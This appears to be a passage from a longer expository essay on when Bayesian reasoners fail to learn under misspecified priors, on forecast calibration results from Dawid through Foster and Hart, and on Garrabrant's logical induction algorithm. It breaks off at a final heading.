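Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian will almost certainly find the true hypothesis if unlimited data would be enough to identify it. But "almost certainly" here means with probability 1 under the Bayesian's own prior, so the theorem allows the Bayesian to fail on any set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is zero. Suppose someone is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.7. They meet the theorem's condition, because enough flips would distinguish the two values. But if the coin is fair, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will discover this, because their prior gives a fair coin zero probability.

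In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about opinions merging. If a reasoner gives some probability to every event that has a real chance of happening, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, its forecasts of the entire future will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. The universal predictor meets this condition in any computable world. The reasoner that considers only 0.2 and 0.7 doesn't meet it for a fair coin, because it gives zero probability to the share of heads settling at one half, which is what will happen.

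Ada, who started from Laplace's prior, doesn't meet the condition either, because she gave zero probability to exactly 0.5. Her forecasts for the next toss still converge to 0.5, because she gave some probability to every range around it. David Freedman proved in 1963 that this is enough whenever an observation has finitely many possible results.

Freedman also showed that a Bayesian can fail to learn the truth when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose each observation is the number of tosses needed to get a head, and the coin's chance of heads is 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet makes a Bayesian ever more certain that the chance is 3/4. In 1965 he proved that most combinations of a prior and a truth, in one technical sense of "most", lead to failure in problems like this.

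The prior in Freedman's example was contrived, but in 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found failures with the kind of prior statisticians actually used. In their example, someone estimates a quantity from repeated measurements without knowing how the measurement errors are distributed. For some error distributions, the estimate can keep swinging between two wrong values no matter how many measurements are taken.

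These failures depend on how nearness to the truth is measured. Lorraine Schwartz showed in 1965 that a Bayesian will find the true distribution of the data if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount per observation by which a hypothesis's logarithmic loss exceeds the truth's. It also determines which hypotheses a Bayesian ends up favouring when all of them are false.

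### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false will come to favour the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only the hypotheses that its probability of heads is 0.7 and that it is 0.2. The first has a divergence of 0.087 per toss and the second has 0.223, so the Bayesian will settle on 0.7.

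Each head multiplies the odds for 0.7 over 0.2 by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. One head and one tail together multiply them by 1.3125, and after 100 evenly split tosses the odds have grown by a factor of

$$1.3125^{50}\approx 800{,}000$$

If the reasoner started with equal weights, it is now more than 99.999% sure that the chance of heads is 0.7. Before the first toss, it would have given heads a probability of 0.45, the average of 0.2 and 0.7. A hundred accurate observations have moved its forecast from 0.45 to 0.7, which is further from the truth.

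A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads gives 50 heads or fewer in 100 tosses only about once in 45,000 attempts, and a 0.2 chance fits the observed tosses even worse. The reasoner could work this out just by thinking, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it would not lead the reasoner to reject them all. For that, the reasoner would need a correction rule, such as an instruction to look for new hypotheses when all the old ones fit badly.

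### Taking only part of each step

A reasoner can also do better by changing its mind less than Bayes' rule tells it to. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study one who moves only a fraction *γ* of the way from its present probability *q* to the probability *B* that Bayes' rule would give:

$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,q+\gamma B$$

The fraction shrinks as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that the reasoner never stops learning; 1/*n* at observation *n* works. The paper proves that such a reasoner's forecasts converge to the best forecasts that any weighted average of its hypotheses can give. For the fair coin, a weight of 0.4 on the 0.2 hypothesis and 0.6 on the 0.7 hypothesis gives 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.5, so the reasoner ends up forecasting correctly even though both hypotheses are false.

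Suppose the weight on the 0.7 hypothesis is 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, a head raises it to 0.84 and a tail then lowers it only to 0.66, so balanced evidence pushes it upwards. If the reasoner instead moves only a tenth of the way to each Bayesian update, the same head and tail take the weight from 0.600 to 0.624 and back to 0.600. Small steps would on average lower a weight that starts at 0.8 and raise one that starts below 0.6.

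The coin is a convenient example because the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If they were 0.6 and 0.7, no average of them would give 0.5, and the cautious reasoner would settle on 0.6 just as a Bayesian would. But averages can help with less obvious mistakes. Bervoets and colleagues describe someone who assumes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. A Bayesian who considers only patterns in which diet and sleep are unrelated can't learn the connection, but the cautious reasoner can, because an average of several such patterns can produce a correlation.

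Caution is a disadvantage when the aim is to identify a hypothesis and not just to forecast. In another of their examples, a signal appears two times in three if a certain claim is true and one time in three if it is false. The reasoner thinks these chances are 9 in 10 and 1 in 10. If the claim is true, a Bayesian becomes certain of it despite exaggerating the strength of the evidence, while the cautious reasoner's probability for it settles at 17/24, or 0.71. If the claim is true but the reasoner has the signal backwards, the Bayesian becomes certain that the claim is false, while the cautious reasoner settles at 7/24, or 0.29, which is still on the wrong side of one half but much less wrong.

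When one of the hypotheses is true, the cautious reasoner also finds it, but more slowly. Like meta-induction, the method protects the reasoner if its assumptions are wrong.

The method could also show the reasoner that the truth isn't on its list of hypotheses. This follows if the reasoner's probabilities never settle on a single hypothesis and no two hypotheses make the same forecasts. Bervoets and colleagues suggest turning this into a formal test, which would give the reasoner a warning that Bayes' rule doesn't, though the reasoner would still need tosses to get it.

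### Why removing all bias is no cure

*Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2010) proves that judging theories only by how well they fit the data, without a prior, fails even for a reasoner with unlimited powers of reasoning. In the paper's model, the reasoner forecasts a 0 or a 1 in each period. Its theories are all the patterns that a program can generate, and one of them is true.

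In one example, two commuters have checked whether a bus runs in six successive 12-hour periods and recorded 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means it ran. Sally expects the alternation to continue. Lisa wants to be objective, and notices that countless other patterns fit the record equally well. For every pattern that continues with a 0, another has the same past and continues with a 1. If she chooses evenly between the two groups, she will be right half the time, even after a million observations.

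Sally does better because she ranks the theories in advance and uses the highest-ranked one consistent with the data. Every mistake rules out the theory she was using. If the true pattern is billionth on her list, she will make at most 999,999,999 mistakes, so her share of correct forecasts approaches 100%. The order of the list affects only how long this takes.

The ranking must put every theory at some finite position. Gilboa and Samuelson describe a reasoner who prefers theories that predict a 1 in the first period, breaks ties by preferring those that predict a 1 in the second, and so on. If every outcome is 0, infinitely many theories rank ahead of the true one, so the reasoner predicts a 1 every time and is always wrong, which is worse than Lisa's guessing.

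Lisa's problem may only be that she switches theories too often. She could instead pick one at random and keep it until it fails. Gilboa and Samuelson show that this works if every theory has a fixed positive weight in the random choice. But infinitely many theories can't all have the same positive weight, so Lisa would have to favour some over others, which is the bias she wanted to avoid.

When the world is partly random, even the true theory makes some wrong predictions. A reasoner who insists on a perfect fit will discard it and move between theories that have fit the data by chance. Gilboa and Samuelson show that the reasoner can learn how much error to tolerate by watching its own behaviour. If it keeps switching theories, its standard is too strict and it should tolerate more error. If the true theory is right 90% of the time, a reasoner who does this will also approach 90% accuracy.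 This correction rule relies on a record of how the theories performed.

If the world's true pattern is missing from the reasoner's list of theories, the reasoner can protect itself by guessing at random whenever its average score falls noticeably below one half. This prevents it from doing worse than chance in the long run, but it doesn't reveal the missing theory. No reasoner that a computer could run can escape the problem completely, because some program could always calculate the reasoner's next forecast and then produce the opposite.

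## A weather forecaster who is certain of being well calibrated

A Bayesian whose prior leaves out the truth might still hope to learn from its own record that something is wrong. Weather forecasters have an unusually clear record, because they give a probability of rain every day and see the outcome the next day. Suppose one of them finds that it rained on only 200 of the first 1,000 days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. If she is coherent, she can't make the obvious correction of saying 20% from now on whenever she would have said 30%. She was also certain from the start that in the long run she would never need this correction.

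### A theorem about confidence in oneself

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who works one day at a time and conditionalizes on everything she has seen is certain of being well calibrated. This holds for any set of days a critic picks to test her, as long as the critic decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. The decision can depend on the forecast itself, so the set might contain every day given about a 30% chance of rain, or every day that follows a wet one. Without this restriction, the critic could pick only the dry days, and her forecasts of rain would look too high.

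After *k* days, let *r<sub>k</sub>* be the share of days in the test set on which it rained, and *f<sub>k</sub>* the average forecast for those days. If the test set goes on forever, then

$$r_k-f_k\to 0$$

with probability one according to the forecaster's own prior.

The proof uses the martingale property. Let the surprise on a given day be the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. The forecaster always expects tomorrow's surprise to average zero, whatever has happened so far, because her forecast is her probability. Now divide the first surprise in the test set by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. The variance of this total never exceeds

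$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots\right)\approx 0.41$$

A martingale with bounded variance almost surely converges. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the surprises, which equals *r<sub>k</sub>* − *f<sub>k</sub>*, goes to zero.

The forecaster is nearly as confident about long finite records. She assigns a probability of about one in two trillion to rain falling on 200 or fewer of the first 1,000 days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

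Her confidence does not depend on her skill. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is as certain of being calibrated as the best meteorologist. Kadane expected the person's forecasts to fail within days.

### Why she can't just say 20%

The forecaster's 30% for tomorrow is her probability given everything she knows, including her record of 200 wet days out of 1,000. If she then says that the record makes the chance 20%, she gives one event two probabilities on the same information. Her prior treats the days to which she gives 30% as independent, like tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. So by her own standards, the shortage of rain was bad luck and gives her no information about tomorrow.

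A bookmaker could exploit a forecaster's plan to recalibrate. Suppose her prior implies a 30% chance of rain on the day after a particular bad record, but she plans to trade at 20% if that record appears. The bookmaker sells her a 30-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains that day and is refundable if the record never appears. If the record does appear, he buys the ticket back for 20 dollars before the day begins, so she loses 10 dollars whether or not it rains.

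Recalibration can be coherent when feedback arrives only after all the judgments. Suppose someone estimates a thousand quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, before learning any of the answers. They can suspect in advance that their estimates tend to be too low, and if the first answers confirm it, they can raise the rest. J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that such a person should treat even unrelated quantities as connected, because the same mind estimated them all. The weather forecaster gets her feedback daily, so she should already have adjusted her forecasts for any such suspicion.

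She can still learn by updating her prior. Suppose a computer model gives a 30% chance of rain on certain days, and she isn't sure how far to trust it. Her prior about those days is equivalent to having seen 3 wet ones and 7 dry ones, so she also starts at 30%. After 1,000 such days, 200 of them wet, her forecast is 203/1,010, or about 20%. She has corrected the model's figure by conditionalizing, and her own forecasts will have been close to 20% for most of that time. The only probability she can't coherently correct is her final one, which already reflects all her evidence.

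Dawid adds that if her prior covers a range of possible processes, including the true one, her forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated in fact. A record like 200 wet days out of 1,000 therefore suggests that her prior is misspecified.

A simple check can miss the problem, though. Suppose she assumes that each day's weather is independent of the last and learns only the overall rate of rain. In fact, it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days that follow a wet one. Her forecasts settle at 50%, which matches the overall rate. Checking only the days after rain would reveal the error, but she gave that pattern a probability of zero, so she will keep forecasting 50%.

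These results weakened Dawid's confidence in coherence. Giving miscalibration a probability of zero seemed to him to go against the spirit of Cromwell's rule, because miscalibration is common. He thought a forecaster could reasonably ignore only some possible events, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and changing or discarding them when they don't. He admitted that following this correction rule is incoherent and that nothing guaranteed it would lead to better forecasts.

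Kadane saw less of a problem. A full prior would have to settle in advance how the forecaster would respond to every possible discovery, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet. He asked why a forecaster who had done this should change anything now, but he said that no human could do it. That weakens the case against recalibrating in practice, because someone without a complete prior may only be filling a gap in it when she responds to a bad record. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, later combined the view of probability as personal belief with Karl Popper's idea that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

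The forecaster would not find a correction rule even if she spent forever working out the consequences of her prior, because one of those consequences is that she is calibrated.

### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid left open whether some prior could adjust to its own record well enough to be calibrated whatever the weather. He doubted it, and three years later Oakes proved him right in a one-page note, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) gives a simple version of the argument.

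For any fixed method of turning past weather into a forecast, there is a sequence of weather that makes it badly calibrated. In this sequence, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or more. The average forecast is therefore below 50% on the days when it always rains, and at least 50% on the days when it never rains. If the sequence continues forever, at least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast always differs from the frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

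The weather doesn't have to respond to the forecasts for this to happen, because a fixed method has a fixed bad sequence, which may be very ordinary. For a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule, it starts like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

The weather simply alternates. The forecaster says exactly 50% on every odd-numbered day, and every one of those days is dry.

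A different method could predict alternating weather perfectly, but it would be miscalibrated on some other sequence. Recalibrating by a fixed rule doesn't avoid the problem, because a forecaster who does this is using another method. The argument applies to that method too, even if its forecasts are incoherent.

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every method has uncountably many bad sequences, and that uncountably many sequences each defeat every method a computer could run. Dawid replied that an uncountable set can still be negligible. For example, uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1 have no 7 in their decimal expansion, but the chance of drawing one at random is zero. Similarly, every computable Bayesian gives a total probability of zero to the sequences that defeat all computable methods.

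Belot answered by measuring size differently, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns extending a weather history, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants her to fail. On each turn, the second player adds days whose weather goes against the forecast until the average gap for either low or high forecasts reaches 0.25. If 1,000 days with low forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, another 1,000 with rain every time would be enough. Even if the first player repairs the average, the second can always ruin it again, so the gap never settles at zero. Topologists call a property typical when the second player can always secure it in a game like this. Failure of calibration is therefore typical for every forecasting method.

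Neither measure of size is neutral. Dawid's relies on the priors whose trustworthiness is in dispute. Under Belot's, the share of wet days never settles in a typical history, because the second player could also alternate ever longer wet and dry spells. Few people would expect that of real weather or of a coin, so the result is poor evidence that actual forecasters will fail.

It better supports Belot's narrower complaint, which is that Bayesians who equate rationality with coherence must be certain of success at a task even when they know that failure is, in this sense, typical. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot makes a similar charge about other learning problems. He accepts that practical statisticians needn't worry, since calibration over an infinite future has little to do with their work.

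### Forecasting with a random choice

The adversary wins by knowing which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated whatever the weather does. They had written up the result by 1991, but Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected it without review because they thought it couldn't be true.

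*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual rules, under which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws. It may know that she will say 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, but it must choose the weather before it learns which she said. If it saw the draw first, it could defeat her as before.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides whether it rains. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any randomizing, she could work out the true chance of rain each day, announce it rounded to the nearest 10%, and be well calibrated over enough days. So she has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that a single randomized strategy works against all of them. Having a good reply to each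 strategy does not in general guarantee a single reply that works against all of them (every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of every child), but it does in games with finitely many strategies when the players may randomize.

Hart also shows that forecasting for *N*<sup>3</sup> days is enough for an average error of at most 1/*N*. Getting the error down to 10 percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and getting it down to one point takes at most a million days, or about 2,700 years.

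The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without saying what it is. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give one that a person could follow with a notebook. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. She has said 30% on 20 days, 8 of them wet, so it rained 10 points too often. She has said 40% on another 20 days, 4 of them wet, so it rained 20 points too seldom. Tomorrow she says 30% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3, which makes her average past error zero:

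$$\frac{2}{3}\times 10-\frac{1}{3}\times 20=0$$

If it rains, she may make the 30% record slightly worse or improve the 40% record, which is twice as far off. If it stays dry, she may improve the 30% record or make the 40% record worse. Either way, the two effects nearly cancel on average. If she always randomizes between neighbouring forecasts like this, her long-run expected calibration error is at most 5 points, half the distance between neighbouring forecasts.

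The forecaster needs to randomize only because the test scores nearby forecasts, such as 49.9% and 50%, separately. Foster and Hart prove that if the scorer groups nearby forecasts together, with weights that change smoothly, a forecaster can guarantee calibration without randomizing, even if she announces each forecast before the adversary chooses the weather. Laplace's rule does well on this looser test in alternating weather, since its forecasts approach 50% and half the days are wet.

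### Calibration without knowing anything about weather

The forecaster with the notebook never looks at a barometer. She chooses each number to balance her past errors rather than to predict tomorrow's weather, so Foster and Hart call her method "backcasting". Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has learned the truth.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. A third, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is miscalibrated but obviously knows more than the second. Their average squared errors, known as Brier scores, rank them better:

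| Forecasts on odd and even days | Calibration error | Error from grouping unlike days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the sum of two errors. The first measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The second is large when the forecaster gives the same forecast to both rainy and dry days.

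A stricter calibration test would check odd and even days separately, and the forecaster who always says 50% would fail it. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that if two sequences of forecasts both pass a sufficiently strict test of this kind, they must eventually agree. But Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, report that some randomized forecasting method can pass every check in any list that a computer could work through. They point out that a forecaster using such a method can look back from some distant date and see that her forecasts fit the past, but has no guarantee that they will fit the future.

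Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably by randomizing their forecasts.

One way around this is to compare forecasters with each other, since some tests can pick out the informed one if there is one. Another is to exploit limits on computing. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by finding the factors of large numbers, which mathematicians think no ordinary computer can do efficiently. A forecaster with unlimited thinking time could find the factors, so on this test extra time would help her look informed without teaching her anything about the weather.

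### Recalibrating anyway

Randomizing from a notebook achieves calibration but makes no use of what the forecaster knows. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that she can use her knowledge and still correct her forecasts. She replaces each forecast she would have given with the share of wet days among the earlier days on which she would have given the same forecast. This is essentially the obvious remedy that Dawid found incoherent. Yet whatever the weather, it lowers her Brier score by at least her calibration error, minus a term that shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

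Suppose that on days when she would forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rains independently with probability 20%. Over 1,000 such days, her total squared error would average 170 without the correction and about 161 with it. If 30% were the correct probability, the correction would raise her expected total from 210 to about 211.6, because it would replace a correct figure with estimates from a limited record. A coherent forecaster is certain that her 30% is correct, so she expects the correction only to increase her error. As with meta-induction, she might still accept that small increase as protection against being wrong.

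Dawid worried that an incoherent correction was not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Forty years later, Foster and Hart showed that a correction can be guaranteed to reduce squared error. The corrected forecasts may not be perfectly calibrated, but a randomized version of the method achieves both calibration and the lower squared error.

Calibration also has a practical value that doesn't depend on the forecaster's knowledge. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people can act on calibrated forecasts at face value, whatever their goals. A cautious traveller might take an umbrella at 20% and a hardier one only at 70%, and in the long run neither would do better by reading "30%" as some other figure. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Where wet and dry days alternate, travellers who rely on the forecaster who always says 50% will either carry an umbrella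 on every dry day or go without one on every wet day.

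## A program that corrects its beliefs about arithmetic by thinking

A reasoner who is unsure about arithmetic can find answers by calculating, whereas the weather forecaster had to wait for each day's weather before she could learn from it. About one in 18 whole numbers near 68 million is prime, so someone who knew only this would put the probability that 67,867,967 is prime at about 0.06. After checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, they should raise this to about 0.21, and after trying enough other divisors they would know whether it is prime.

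This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, and a program that only looks for proofs has no way to express it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. FairBot either finds the proof within its time limit or doesn't, so it can't express how likely the other program is to cooperate.

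In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic and revises those probabilities for as long as it runs. It can start with absurd probabilities and still approach coherent ones without observing the world.

### Sentences as stocks

The algorithm treats a sentence as a stock. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the algorithm's probability for it. At a price of 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares for 75 cents each.

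A separate program, the prover, publishes theorems. Each round of the computation is called a "day". On day *n*, for example, the prover might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

The traders are also programs. On day *n*, a trader reads all past prices and outputs how many shares it would buy or sell at each possible price that day. It must compute these orders in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary smoothly with the price, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

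Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so the algorithm needs a way to value shares that haven't paid out. It considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems so far, using only the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If the prover then publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining labelling, even if nobody ever proves either one on its own.

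Let *T<sub>i</sub>* be a trader's purchases and sales on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and let *W* be a labelling that fits the theorems published by day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the values

$$W(T_1+T_2+\cdots+T_n)$$

over all days and all such labellings have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a finite amount and its possible profit grows for ever. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

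This is a weaker requirement than immunity to Dutch books. A bookmaker can set up a Dutch book against a reasoner by knowing one theorem the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is immune. A logical inductor can lose money to a better-informed trader, but only a limited amount.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Each day, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It adds another trader from a list that includes every efficient one. To make the list, it goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit.
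2. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, in which trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 2<sup>-*k*-*b*</sup>.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader would gain at most 2<sup>-*n*</sup> dollars, whichever sentences are true.

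Such prices always exist. Suppose each price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the large trader would buy at it, or subtracting the number it would sell, without going below 0 or above 1. Because orders vary smoothly with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries combinations of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough.

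Suppose the large trader consists of only two traders, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. At a price of *p*, the first orders 0.8 − *p* shares in some sentence and the second orders 0.2 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. Their weighted orders cancel when

$$\frac{1}{4}(0.8-p)+\frac{1}{8}(0.2-p)=0$$

which gives a price of 0.60. If the second trader keeps losing money on sentences like this one, its budget forces it to place smaller orders, and the price moves towards 0.80.

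The large trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. If some ordinary trader could gain without limit, one of its budgeted copies could too. The large trader would receive a fixed share of that copy's gains, while all the other copies together could cost it at most 2 dollars. The large trader would then gain without limit, which contradicts the 1 dollar maximum, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

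### A digit of pi at 30 cents

About one in ten digits of pi is a 7. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is a 7", and a trader keeps selling. Nine times in ten it keeps the 30 cents, and one time in ten it pays out a dollar and loses 70 cents overall. Its average gain per share is

$$0.9\times 0.30-0.1\times 0.70=0.20$$

After a thousand sales it has made about 200 dollars, and its profit will keep growing. A logical inductor can't allow that, so the price can't stay at 0.30. Selling is profitable at any price above 0.10, and buying at any price below, so the price must approach 0.10.

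The trader has to limit its risk. If it sold a share every day while the prover was still working on the first digit, it could have a thousand shares outstanding and lose 700 dollars if every digit turned out to be a 7. So it waits until the prover has settled one digit before betting on the next, and makes its 20 cents per settled digit instead of per day.

The digits must also be hard to calculate. An efficient trader can compute the *n*th digit of pi by day *n*, and its trades would push the price to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions that grow extremely fast. The first three are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has too many digits for anyone to write down. Their theorem gives a price near 0.10 if no efficient rule can pick out an endless series of these positions in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This condition seems likely to hold for pi, but they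 assume it without proving it.

### What the prices are guaranteed to do

Most of the theorems follow the same pattern as the pi example. If a certain fault in the prices lasted forever, some efficient trader could make an unlimited profit from it.

The price of every sentence converges. With *P<sub>n</sub>(A)* for the price of A on day *n*, the limit

$$P_\infty(A)=\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(A)$$

always exists. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time.

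The limiting prices are also coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and if the axioms rule out A and B both being true, then

$$P_\infty(A\text{ or }B)=P_\infty(A)+P_\infty(B)$$

If a share in A cost 70 cents and a share in its negation cost 50, a trader would sell one of each for 1.20 dollars and pay out 1 dollar, whichever was true. Such trades push the sum of the two prices toward 1 dollar, while other traders, who know something about A, affect the price at which each share settles.

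A program could become coherent in the limit just by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can become confident in theorems before their proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write out an endless list of theorems A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on, then *P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>n</sub>)* approaches 1, even if the proof of A<sub>n</sub> arrives long after day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

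The prices are unbiased when feedback arrives in time. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if A<sub>i</sub> is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it, and let the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, between 0 and 1, pick out a test set, as the critic did with the weather forecaster's days. Then

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(A_i)-t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}\to 0$$

provided that the test set is endless, that an efficient rule selects it, and that an efficient program can work out each result before the next price is due. The forecaster was certain of a similar result, but only according to her own prior. This one is about what the axioms really prove.

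Slow feedback weakens the guarantee. Suppose a million sentences in a row all depend on whether the same remote digit is even. A price of 0.50 is reasonable for each of them, but they will turn out either all true or all false, so the prices will look badly biased for a while.

Even a sentence that refers to its own price can't defeat the market the way adversarial weather defeats a fixed forecasting method. One example is "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. For large *n*, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no trader whose orders vary smoothly with the price can profit from knowing which side it is on. The looser calibration test, which groups nearby forecasts together, protects a forecaster in much the same way.

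Two other results concern what a logical inductor expects of its own later prices. Let *E<sub>n</sub>* be its expectation on day *n*, and *f(n)* some later day. Then, with an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows,

$$P_n(A_n)\approx E_n\bigl[P_{f(n)}(A_n)\bigr]$$

This result, "no expected net update", is the martingale property for a reasoner that learns by thinking. Once it has learned how its prices behave, it can't predict which way more thinking will move them on average. The second result is self-trust, which says roughly that

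$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p$$

A logical inductor's probability for A, given that it will later assign A a probability above 0.95, is already at least about 0.95, even if its current unconditional probability for A is low. But it doesn't defer to its later probabilities in every case, because it can recognize paradoxical sentences about them.

### Recovering from zero

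Unlike a Bayesian, a logical inductor can recover after giving the truth a probability of zero, because its guarantees still hold if its prices are replaced on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or choose the first million days' prices at random, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Traders could make only a finite profit from those days, and they would need unlimited profit to exploit the market.

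A bias in the order of the traders doesn't prevent recovery either. Moving a useful trader from tenth place on the list to thousandth divides its weight by 2<sup>990</sup>, but the weight is still positive, and the trader's profits could grow without limit if the pricing errors it exploits persisted.

The limiting prices are also never dogmatic. If the axioms don't refute A, then *P<sub>∞</sub>(A)* is greater than 0, and if they don't prove A, it is less than 1. If the price of a sentence that the axioms can't refute sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth a dollar.

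The same theorem about finite changes shows how little the guarantees constrain prices on any particular day. The price of a sentence on day 1,000,000 could still belong to the bad stretch, and the criterion provides no way to tell.

### Why the pessimist can accept all this

Unlike the reasoner in the opening question, a logical inductor has a rule for repairing its own faults. The traders test the prices for faults, and the algorithm moves the prices until the traders can no longer profit. The proofs provide feedback, as the next day's weather does for a forecast, but they count as thinking here because they come from calculation.

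The correction needs both the traders and the prover. Without traders, the program would set a sentence's price to $1 when a proof arrived and $0 when a refutation did. It would be right about everything the prover had settled, but its original biases would remain everywhere else. Without the prover, traders could still correct the prices of A and not-A when they added up to $1.20. But a price of 30 cents on a particular digit of pi being 7 could last forever, because no bet on it would pay out.

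The algorithm resembles the meta-inductivist, who gave more weight to forecasting methods with better records, but its traders don't have to forecast anything. A trader with no information about whether a sentence is true can still profit from a contradiction between two prices, so the market can combine many small pieces of knowledge.

Trading corrects the prices but not the prover's axioms, just as Peirce's cube-root calculation corrects its starting numbers but not its rule. If someone added a false but consistent axiom, the prices would converge just as reliably on its consequences. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that the framework doesn't explain why we should believe one formal theory instead of another. Ideally, they write, the answer would be "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market".

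### No deadline for being right

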